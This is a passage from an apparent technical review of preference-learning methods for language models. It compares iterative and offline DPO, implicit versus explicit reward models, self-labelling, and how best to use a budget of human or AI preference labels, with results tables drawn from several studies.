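| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
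| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beats offline DPO but falls behind DP3O. With 45% flipped, every round makes it worse, and by the end its answers beat those of its starting model only 16.8% of the time.

Offline DPO is harmed much less. It wins 52.1% of comparisons with the starting model, which suggests that the contradictory labels largely cancelled out and left the policy about where it started. A reward model trained on the same labels applies a consistent, mistaken bias to every new answer, rather than random noise. The loop then selects the answers this bias favors most and trains the policy to write more of them.

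Real datasets are seldom this bad, and at 45% the labels carry almost no information. But the result limits what we can conclude from the gains on clean data. Fresh answers help when the labeller has learned something true, so a developer who starts with doubtful comparisons may do better to keep the dataset fixed.

### The earlier case for fresh answers

Several groups argued in 2024, before these experiments, that on-policy data is valuable in itself. Their models were small and are now outdated, but some of their experiments isolate the effect of fresh answers better than the later experiments do.

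*The Importance of Online Data* gives a formal version of the coverage that offline DPO needs. There must be a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every answer and every policy that training might produce. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the penalty keeps it among those. To see how offline DPO goes wrong, imagine that the data compare answers A and B, and that the reference model never writes a third answer, C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy can get those exactly right and still give nearly all its probability to C, at which point its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

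The same paper proposes HyPO as a remedy, which runs DPO on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. HyPO did better than offline DPO on summarization and chat, so fresh samples can help even without a reward model. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the extra information comes from the reference model and isn't about human preferences. Three of the paper's five authors later worked on Swamy and colleagues' study, which treats poor coverage as one of the causes of the gap.

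Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh samples are worth generating by comparing training methods on toy problems, synthetic language tasks and two standard preference datasets. On-policy sampling helped most when the starting model seldom wrote the highest-scoring answers. When the starting model already favoured good answers, simple offline methods could be enough.

A reward model may be able to score the best answers highly from the beginning, but those scores can't affect training until the policy produces such answers. If the starting model writes one in every thousand attempts, a batch of sixteen samples has only a 1.6% chance of including one. If a round of training makes these answers ten times as likely, the chance rises to 15%, and a second such round raises it to 81%.

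Tajwar and colleagues scored all their fresh samples with a reward model trained on the old comparisons, and they themselves asked why fresh samples would help without new human labels. Their experiments show when sampling helps, but do not always use the same labeller to compare fresh and stale answers, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the reward model.

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, came closer to separating the two. They trained mostly 770-million-parameter models with a squared-error relative of the DPO loss, and used an 11-billion-parameter model as the simulated judge. In their online runs, a preference model smaller than the judge labelled new answers at every step. They saved all the labelled pairs from a run and trained a second policy on them, from the same starting point but in random order. Using the original order would have repeated the first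 run.

Shuffling removed most of the advantage on three of the four tasks, where the second policy did little better than ordinary offline DPO-style training. On the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons, it came close to the online policy. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers only need to be recent. Because both policies learned from the same answers with the same labels, neither the quality of the labeller nor the variety of the answers can explain the difference. That leaves timing, or whether the policy sees an answer at a point in training when it is likely to write that answer.

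The effect may be narrower than this suggests. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the winning answers, the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. With policies sixteen times larger, shuffled data also closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks they examined. Timing seems to matter mainly for losses that contrast two answers, as DPO's does, and perhaps less for large models.

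They also tested whether offline training fell short only because it lacked good examples. They had the best online policy write both answers in every pair and the simulated judge label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. It worked better on pairs where at least one answer came from the starting model, even though the answers were worse.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai complain that Tang's and Tajwar's teams both overlooked the quality of the reward model. This is a little unfair to Tang's team, who found that their preference models judged answers more accurately than policies of the same size, and suspected that scoring was easier to learn. They set this explanation aside because the policies' accuracy at judging had little to do with how well they wrote. Offline policies ordered 60 to 70% of the original pairs correctly and online policies fewer than half, yet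 the online policies wrote better. But that result is about the policies being trained, while the argument for a separate reward model depends on how accurately the labeller judges.

Fresh samples can help without violating the data-processing inequality because they give the policy information that was already in the human comparisons but that it has not yet learned. A reward model assigns a score to every possible answer, and the labels on any one batch convey only a small part of what the model has learned. If the policy has changed, more passes over an old batch repeat information it has already learned. Using the reward model on a new batch provides labels for the answers the policy gives now.

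Kim and colleagues tested the benefit of new batches directly, using one fixed reward model to label the answers. On summarization, they trained one policy for five rounds on fresh answers and another for five passes over the answers from the first round. The policy trained on fresh answers kept improving, while the other leveled off early and declined after its first pass.

A similar difference appeared in general chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes over fixed pairs raised this to 41.3%, while three refresh rounds raised it to 45.4%. The reward model was trained on outside data, so some of the overall improvement reflects new information, but the gap between the two policies does not. The offline policy did worse, at 36.5%, when the reward model supplied probabilities instead of definite winners, so the benefit of soft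 labels in DP3O does not extend to every setting. With soft labels, the refreshed policy reached 44.0%, 7.5 points above the offline policy.

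## Can the policy's implicit reward label as well as a separate model?

After one round of DPO, a developer can use the policy's implicit reward to score answers. If it ranked new answers as well as a separate reward model trained on the same pairs, the loop would not need the separate model. The usual test is accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that a scorer orders correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy suits this question because DPO learns only which answer won, not the size of the gap between the two answers' scores.

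### The first direct test

In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on the same preference pairs, starting from the same instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). They repeated this with three training sets: UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose the preferred responses, and Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, where people did. They tested each scorer on held-out pairs from its own training set and on pairs from five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three training sets.

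| Starting model | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

The explicit model and the implicit reward performed about equally on familiar data, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit reward lost 3% on average and 7% at most.

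Those datasets differ from the training data in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also tested changes to the prompts and the answers separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and tested on answers from Llama-3-8B, before and after iterative DPO. This second change is very close to the one a labeller faces in a refresh round. The explicit model was more accurate under both changes.

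There were exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored about a point higher than the explicit model on two other chat datasets and averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, compared with the explicit model's 56.3%. With the other two training sets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by six or seven points.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a difference of a few points in labelling accuracy affects the policy trained on the labels. They ran two refresh rounds on Gemma-2B, changing only the labeller. Each round used eight answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4's answers.

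| Labeller | Starting model | After plain DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Plain DPO gained 3.8 points with the explicit model's labels and 1.0 with the implicit reward's. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each gain has a sampling error of about a point, and the smaller one could be noise. The difference between the labellers is more reliable, but it comes from one small model that scores poorly throughout.

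### How an implicit reward gets tied to particular words

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap. The gap is puzzling because the two scorers can share the same starting network, data and loss, and differ only in how the score is computed from the network.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai noted that an explicit reward model applies one list of weights to the network's representation $h$ of the finished answer, while the implicit reward sums one term per token. Those terms depend on the final layer, a matrix $U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies $h$ for the text so far by $U$, and a softmax converts the results into next-token probabilities.

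Two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so an explicit reward model gives them similar scores. But if their wording differs, the policy's implicit rewards for them depend on different rows of $U$, and the effect of training on one row does not necessarily carry over to another.

Answers of one word show this most clearly. Suppose that the chosen answer to a prompt is "Yes" and the rejected one "No", and that the representations stay fixed, so that DPO can change only $U$. The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, in which the softmax's denominator cancels:

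$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{No} \mid x) = \big(U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}\big)^\top h_x.$$

A training step therefore changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same however long training lasts, so their implicit rewards remain equal and the policy can't be used to choose between them. An explicit reward model can distinguish them if the representation of "Sure" is close to that of "Yes".

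Their rewards do change, but they change together. Probabilities must add up to one, so making "Yes" more likely makes other answers less likely. The table shows one small update from invented starting probabilities, with changes in reward given as multiples of a common step size.

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.4 | +0.7 |
| Sure | 0.4 | −0.3 |
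| No (rejected) | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The policy has just learned that agreement is good, and the reward for "Sure" has fallen.

Razin and colleagues prove the general result for one-token answers and fixed representations. On pairs of tokens absent from the training data, an implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50%, however good the representations are. With enough training, an explicit reward model correctly ranks every pair that the maximum-margin boundary between the chosen and rejected training answers would rank correctly. It therefore succeeds if the network's representations already separate good answers from bad ones, but otherwise success isn't guaranteed.

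Longer answers need more bookkeeping. Take one update on a pair with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, and a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. For the explicit model, with the representations still fixed, the new answer's score changes in proportion to

$$h_{\bar x,\bar y}^\top\big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big),$$

so it rises if the new answer resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every position $k$ in the new answer and every position $l$ in a training answer $v$. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient:

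$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi_\theta(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi_\theta(t \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t \mid x, v_{<l}).$$

The terms for the chosen answer count positively and those for the rejected answer negatively. If the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive, and similarity to the chosen answer raises the new answer's reward, as it should. If the tokens differ but either would fit in the other's place, the coefficient is usually negative. For "Sure" and the chosen "Yes", it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.34 = −0.46. So similarity in meaning, which an explicit reward model relies on, can lower the reward of a good answer that uses different words.

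### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The derivation holds the representations fixed, but in the experiments Razin and colleagues trained all the weights. In the simplest experiment, each prompt was a question about whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen answers that agree and four rejected answers that disagree, then trained both kinds of scorer from four small models. Both kinds ordered these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were only about 2% accurate. They ordered the paraphrases almost exactly backwards, as one would expect from negative coefficients.

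This setup is close to a worst case, because the training data contains only eight different answers and a scorer can succeed by memorizing their wording. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ordinary preference data, with six models of one to eight billion parameters. They trained one set of scorers on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers or translate them into French and Spanish. They trained another set on RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions.

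| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward was almost perfect on one set of mathematical solutions but scored 51.5 on another, little better than guessing, while the explicit model did no worse on the second set. Razin and colleagues also count the held-out UltraFeedback pairs as a mild change of wording, since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but not in phrasing. This would explain the explicit model's lead on those pairs.

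In the third row, however, where the subject itself changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward was ten points better. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. In the last row, both kinds of scorer were near chance, so it gives little support to either. Lin and colleagues' claim that implicit rewards generalize less well is still too broad, because implicit rewards can do well on new subjects even though they are fragile to new wording.

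The size of the gap also seems to depend on training. Lin and colleagues searched for the number of passes, learning rate and β that gave the implicit reward its best accuracy. After that search, the gap for Gemma-2B on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was only 2.7 points, with the separate reward model at 77.5% and the implicit reward at 74.8%.

Two other differences between the scorers could have caused the gap. An explicit model scores only the representation of the finished answer, whereas an implicit reward also depends on representations of the partial answer, which may make it less accurate. Also, only the implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested these differences by training explicit models on the representations at every token and implicit ones without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap. They also trained language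 models to say whether an answer is good, using the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Their main conclusions about explicit models held for these models too, even though these models kept the usual output layer. The gap seems to come from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words.

In a refresh loop, the policy mostly gives reworded or somewhat altered answers to the same kind of prompts from one round to the next, and implicit rewards handle that sort of change badly. This might be less of a problem for a developer who moved to a new subject in each round.

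### Recognizing a route without being able to find one

Razin and colleagues show that a policy can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. So even if scoring is easier than writing, as Swamy and colleagues argue, implicit rewards need not fall behind for that reason.

On a task with right and wrong answers, a policy's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never writes a correct answer. One can construct such a policy by multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ above that of every incorrect answer, but the policy is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to write a correct answer. With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, that factor is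 about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new policy solves it at most once in 45 million.

The matching experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points, or graph, that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but there is no known efficient method for finding one in general. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on prompts that each described a graph with at least one such cycle. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected answer did not. On new graphs, the implicit reward picked the right answer 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The DPO-trained models generated no correct cycles themselves, even for graphs in the training set.

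So an implicit reward can score answers very accurately even if the policy can't generate correct ones. However, the task may make the implicit reward look better than it would elsewhere. A wrong route contains a specific step that joins two unlinked points, which a score built up token by token can readily catch, while a dull or evasive essay has no such step. The experiment also does not show how many examples each kind of scorer needs. Razin and colleagues conclude only that the difficulty of generating good answers does not explain why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately. They accept that it may still explain why DPO produces weaker policies than RLHF does.

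### When each route wins in theory

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different weakness, that a network may be unable to represent its target with any weights. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. The paper compares RLHF with DPO when both have unlimited comparisons of the reference model's answers and train perfectly, and it measures success by the true reward minus the usual KL penalty.

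| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may win |

DPO's supporters have the upper right case in mind, where RLHF loses information from the comparisons by training the policy through a poor reward model. In the lower left case, RLHF has the true reward and can choose the best available policy. DPO instead chooses the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, and when no policy fits them perfectly, that policy may not perform best.

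Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, in which new answers are labeled according to the true preferences. In the lower left case, fresh answers need not help, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme that Feng and colleagues designed for this purpose. They can help when both models are misspecified and the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards that the available policies define. In that case, RLHF and offline DPO produce equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both because it fits the preferences among the policy's current answers.

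Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on safety comparisons. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weakened, and lost when only the reward model was. It also lost when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. The experiments are small, but they suggest that a separate reward model can be worse than the policy's implicit reward.

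Like Swamy and colleagues, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to usually have the harder target, because it must rate each token by how the answer could continue. They add that this rating mixes the reward with the reference model's behavior, since a token's value depends on what the reference model would probably write after it.

The mixing can destroy a pattern that would have made the reward easy to learn. Shi and colleagues construct a case with two-token answers, where $d$ features describe the first token but its reward depends on only $k$ of them. Such a reward is called sparse, and human preferences may often be sparse too, with a few qualities deciding most comparisons. A policy choosing the first token must also account for the second tokens likely to follow, which can depend on all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error is on the order of $k \log d / n$ for an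 explicit reward model and $d/n$ for DPO. If ten of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs about fourteen times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

The proof is less useful in practice than this suggests. To get the smaller error, the explicit model must search over possible sets of ten features, which soon becomes infeasible. A practical version has a weaker guarantee, $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The proof that DPO can do no better than $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, or a million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons, the practical version's guarantee is about 0.008, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The theorem also applies to error on the training pairs, while a labeller must judge new ones.

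Razin and colleagues object that the result depends on an unusual form of reward model and an estimator tailored to the particular reward. Shi and colleagues in effect answer this with an experiment on ordinary networks. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, and found that the reward model was the more accurate of the two as comparisons became scarcer. They also cite Razin and colleagues' accuracy figures in support, but a harder learning target would not explain why the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code.

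### Newer scores on requests for a particular style

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests whether reward models' scores reflect what a user asked for. Each of its 1,097 items contains four answers in different styles, along with prompts that each suit only one of them. In an item about armed robbery, the right choice is a terse definition when the prompt is about legal documents, and a chatty explanation when it is about a safety workshop for teenagers. Language models wrote the answers and the tailored prompts.

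| Scorer | Type | Pairs ordered correctly (%) | Best of four found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5 | 29.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0 | 25.2 |

Guessing would give 50% and 25%, so the implicit rewards showed rather little ability to distinguish better responses from worse ones. But most of these scorers had different training data, so their ranking reflects the datasets as much as the type of reward. For instance, Zephyr's implicit reward scores higher than RM-Mistral-7B, although both models are derived from Mistral-7B.

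The two Tulu models allow a fairer comparison. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built both on Llama 3.1, and its model pages, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM* and *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO*, list the same mixture of preference data. The explicit model's lead of seven points on pairs and eight on the best of four is therefore good evidence that the type of scorer matters. However, Zhou and Li did not train any policy on the labels, and the answers came from other language models. An implicit reward might do better on answers from its own policy.

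### A policy that labels its own answers

Chen and colleagues report this. They ran DICE, their self-labelling method, for two rounds of 300 training steps on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, both already trained with DPO. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Two more rounds of DPO on old pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
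| The same, resetting the reference each round | 4.6 | 22.5 |
| DICE, first round | 19.0 | 25.1 |
| DICE, second round | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Gains of eight and nine points are large, and no outside labeller took part in the new rounds. Further training on the old pairs cannot explain these gains, since it helped Llama only a little and badly damaged Zephyr. Prompting the model to grade its own answers also produced smaller gains than DICE did. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, DICE raised Llama's score from 22.3 to 39.1. The labelled pairs also improved Zephyr when Chen and colleagues trained it with three other losses instead of DPO's, though by less.

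DICE has two safeguards, a length penalty and the old preference pairs it mixes in with the new ones. Without the penalty, the answers that the implicit reward labelled as chosen were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set the penalty's strength to make the two lengths nearly equal. The old pairs come from UltraFeedback, and Chen and colleagues describe them as human preferences, but GPT-4 chose the winners. The next table shows what each safeguard contributed in Zephyr's first round, which started from a score of 12.7.

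| Length penalty | New pairs only | Half new, half old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Balancing the lengths | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Twice as strong | 14.4 | 14.9 |

Nearly all the first-round gain depends on the length penalty. The benchmark's correction for length is only part of the reason, since the penalty also raised the uncorrected win rate from 15.4 to 19.3 when training used only new pairs. The old pairs mattered less once the penalty was in place, although an equal mix of old and new pairs still gave the best results over two rounds. The implicit reward evidently favours long responses strongly, but it also contains useful information about quality that a simple length penalty makes usable.

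This partly reconciles DICE with Lin's result. Lin and colleagues' loop has no length penalty and no old pairs, and its first round of implicit labels raised the score by 0.9 points. Without its safeguards, DICE raised Zephyr's score by 0.6 points. However, the explicit model in Lin's loop also had no length penalty, and its labels raised the score more.

Chen and colleagues also compared the labels directly, using 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers from the first round. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. An explicit reward model that they trained on UltraFeedback, from the same starting model as Zephyr, agreed on 62.4%. Another explicit model, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed on 65.6%. They conclude that an implicit reward has an advantage on answers from its own policy.

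The choice of pairs weakens that conclusion. They came from DICE's dataset, which pairs the highest- and lowest-ranked of sixteen answers, as scored by the implicit reward minus a length penalty. The implicit reward is most confident on these pairs and so most likely to be right, while the explicit models were tested on pairs that another scorer had selected. A fairer test would have used random pairs or let each scorer choose its own best and worst answers.

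The labeller also improves little from one round to the next. DICE makes the previous policy the new reference, so the second round's labeller is $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_1$ the policy after one round. If the first round had reached its optimum with the same β, the DPO derivation implies that this would equal the score used to label the first round's answers, up to a constant for each prompt. The second round would then push the policy further in the same direction without adding new preference information. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the labeller changes somewhat, but Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. They add that the process can collapse if the first DPO run produces a poor implicit reward.

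DICE shows that a developer with only a DPO-trained policy and its old data can gain a good deal from one or two rounds of self-labelling. Chen and colleagues left explicit reward models out of their training runs, so they do not show that labels from a separate model would have helped less. Two other teams ran the loop with both labellers and found the explicit model's labels better, Lin and colleagues by 2.7 points and Zhang, Zhou and Cai by 5.9 on their own measure.

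## Can new labels go straight to the policy?

A policy that labels its own answers soon runs out of new information about what people want. New judgements can instead come from people or a prompted language model in every round. The developer can train the policy on these judgements directly with the DPO loss, as Meta did with human labels for Llama 3, or use them to train a reward model that then labels the policy's answers. Training directly avoids the reward model's errors, but each label covers only one pair of answers.

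### What 10,000 labels can buy

A developer who can collect 10,000 judgements could train the policy on them directly, with one pair of answers for each of 10,000 prompts. The developer could instead use them to train a scorer, have it rank sixteen answers to each of 100,000 prompts, and run DPO on the best and worst of each sixteen.

How good those pairs are depends on the scorer. Let the true quality $q$ of the policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and write the score on the same scale as

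$$s = \rho\, q + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; e,$$

where $e$ is an independent normal variable that stands for everything else affecting the score, and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Such a scorer orders two random answers correctly with probability $1/2 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The table uses ρ = 0.5, which gives 67%, and assumes that the direct labels are always right.

| | Labels used directly | Labels used to train a scorer |
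|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 20,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Pairs for DPO | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Updates in one pass, with batches of 128 | 78 | 781 |
| Average lead of the chosen answer in quality | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Pairs labelled correctly | 100% | 92% |

The mediocre scorer supplies ten times as many pairs, and the pairs are better because each contains the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen answers. Even a scorer that ordered only 60% of random pairs correctly would give the same average lead as perfect direct labels. This takes more computation, because the policy must generate about eighty times as many answers.

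But picking extremes also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. In the selected pairs, the chosen answer leads by 1.8 standard deviations in quality and by 3.1 in $e$. If $e$ is random noise, it averages out over 100,000 pairs, but if it is a bias toward long answers, the policy learns more about length than about quality. Direct labels from people are biased too, but their pairs aren't selected from sixteen answers in a way that amplifies the bias.

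The number of updates also matters. Guo and colleagues visibly changed a policy's behaviour in about 2,000 training steps, using some 256,000 samples. They concluded that no single user could produce enough feedback to personalise a model this way. Several passes over the same labels or a higher learning rate would help, up to a point.

A developer who prefers direct labels can at least choose carefully which pairs to have labelled. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) describes a way to select pairs for DPO that, with limited human feedback, improved results by over 13% relative to the baselines. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes a related method based on Thompson sampling, in which the learner repeatedly draws one plausible guess about the rater's preferences and acts as if it were true. The method beat earlier exploration methods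 with DPO and two similar losses, on models of one to seven billion parameters.

### The same labels, with and without a scorer

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) directly compared the two uses of a label budget. In their synthetic tasks, training began with 1,600 labelled pairs, and between 1,000 and 4,000 more labels arrived as the policy changed. One policy trained only on these labels, with four passes over each batch. The other also trained on 16,000 to 64,000 pairs labelled by a reward model, which had learned only from the same labels.

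In one task, the policy had to fit as many of thirty given words as it could into a short answer. With the reward model, it needed about 100 new labels to reach a score that took 300 without it. The reward model also helped on two other tasks, but made no clear difference on arithmetic expressions. These policies had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Singhal and colleagues then tried Llama-2-7B on ordinary chat prompts, with a budget of 500 GPT-4 judgements that cost $60 per run. The version with a reward model again earned higher scores from the labeller, though AlpacaEval scores showed no consistent pattern.

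For this to work, the reward model had to be updated throughout training and kept separate from the policy. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 labels and then froze it, its accuracy on the current policy's answers fell close to 50% at some points in training. Scoring answers with the policy's own implicit reward failed on two tasks, but a second network trained with the DPO loss did about as well as an ordinary reward model. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a policy trained on its own noisy labels gradually gets worse at scoring answers.

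### Learning from a stream of choices

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported a much larger experiment in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The policy was a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. In place of a human rater, the team used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored two answers and sampled the winner with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the lower-scoring answer sometimes won. The team collected one choice for each of 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from coding to creative writing.

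The team compared four procedures, all with a reward model:

- Offline RLHF collects every choice on the starting model's answers, then trains the reward model, then the policy.
- Periodic RLHF samples from a new policy after every 25,600 choices and retrains both models from scratch.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF that also selects which answers the rater compares.

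In a step of online RLHF, the policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts. The rater compares two of them, chosen at random, and the reward model learns from the choice. The policy then trains on that pair and on the pair of highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It also trains on two pairs for each of 64 more prompts that the rater never sees. The policy therefore trains on 256 pairs for every 64 labels. Even on the labelled pairs, it learns from the reward model's probability rather than the rater's choice.

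The update is a form of reinforcement learning. For an answer $Y$ compared with $Y'$, it changes the policy's weights in the direction

$$\big(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x),$$

with a penalty for moving away from a running average of recent weights. Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that $Y$ wins. The policy trains on each pair in both orders, so with $p = 0.8$ and no $\varepsilon$, the better answer gets a weight of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. The small positive $\varepsilon$ raises both. Without it, performance collapsed after a number of batches unless the team lowered the learning rate, which also cost performance. The term plausibly counteracts a problem familiar from DPO, in which both answers become less likely.

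For exploration, the team added a hundred small networks to the reward model, each giving its own estimate of which answer would win a comparison. The rater sees the two answers on which these estimates vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

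With exploration, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million choices, which is much less certain. To get it, the team fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each procedure, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. It then extended the offline curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as it had collected.

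The team also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. The best such run did somewhat better than offline RLHF, but was "not competitive" with online RLHF. This is the largest published test of the question, but the paper does not specify which losses the team used, how many settings it tried, or whether the direct version had the $\varepsilon$ term. The team developed its main procedures by trial and error, and its exploration method needs a reward model, so it had less reason to tune the direct version. The simulated rater also exactly follows the Bradley–Terry model, which the trained reward model assumes, and the same rater judged the finished policies.

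Even so, the direct run did better than offline RLHF, which had a reward model but learned only from comparisons of the starting model's answers. In this experiment, refreshing the comparisons helped more than having a reward model, and doing both worked best.

### When a language model supplies the labels

The argument from a fixed budget weakens as labels become cheaper. If a prompted language model can judge every pair that the policy writes, no unlabelled pairs are left for a reward model to handle. Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the largest version judged two fresh answers at each training step. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering the prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

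Human raters compared the resulting policy with one trained on the original human preference pairs with offline DPO. They also scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| Task | Online preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Offline preferred (%) | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 | 4.41 | 3.57 |

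In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and RLAIF (reinforcement learning on a reward model trained from AI labels) 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO produced longer summaries, but it also scored higher than the others among summaries of similar length.

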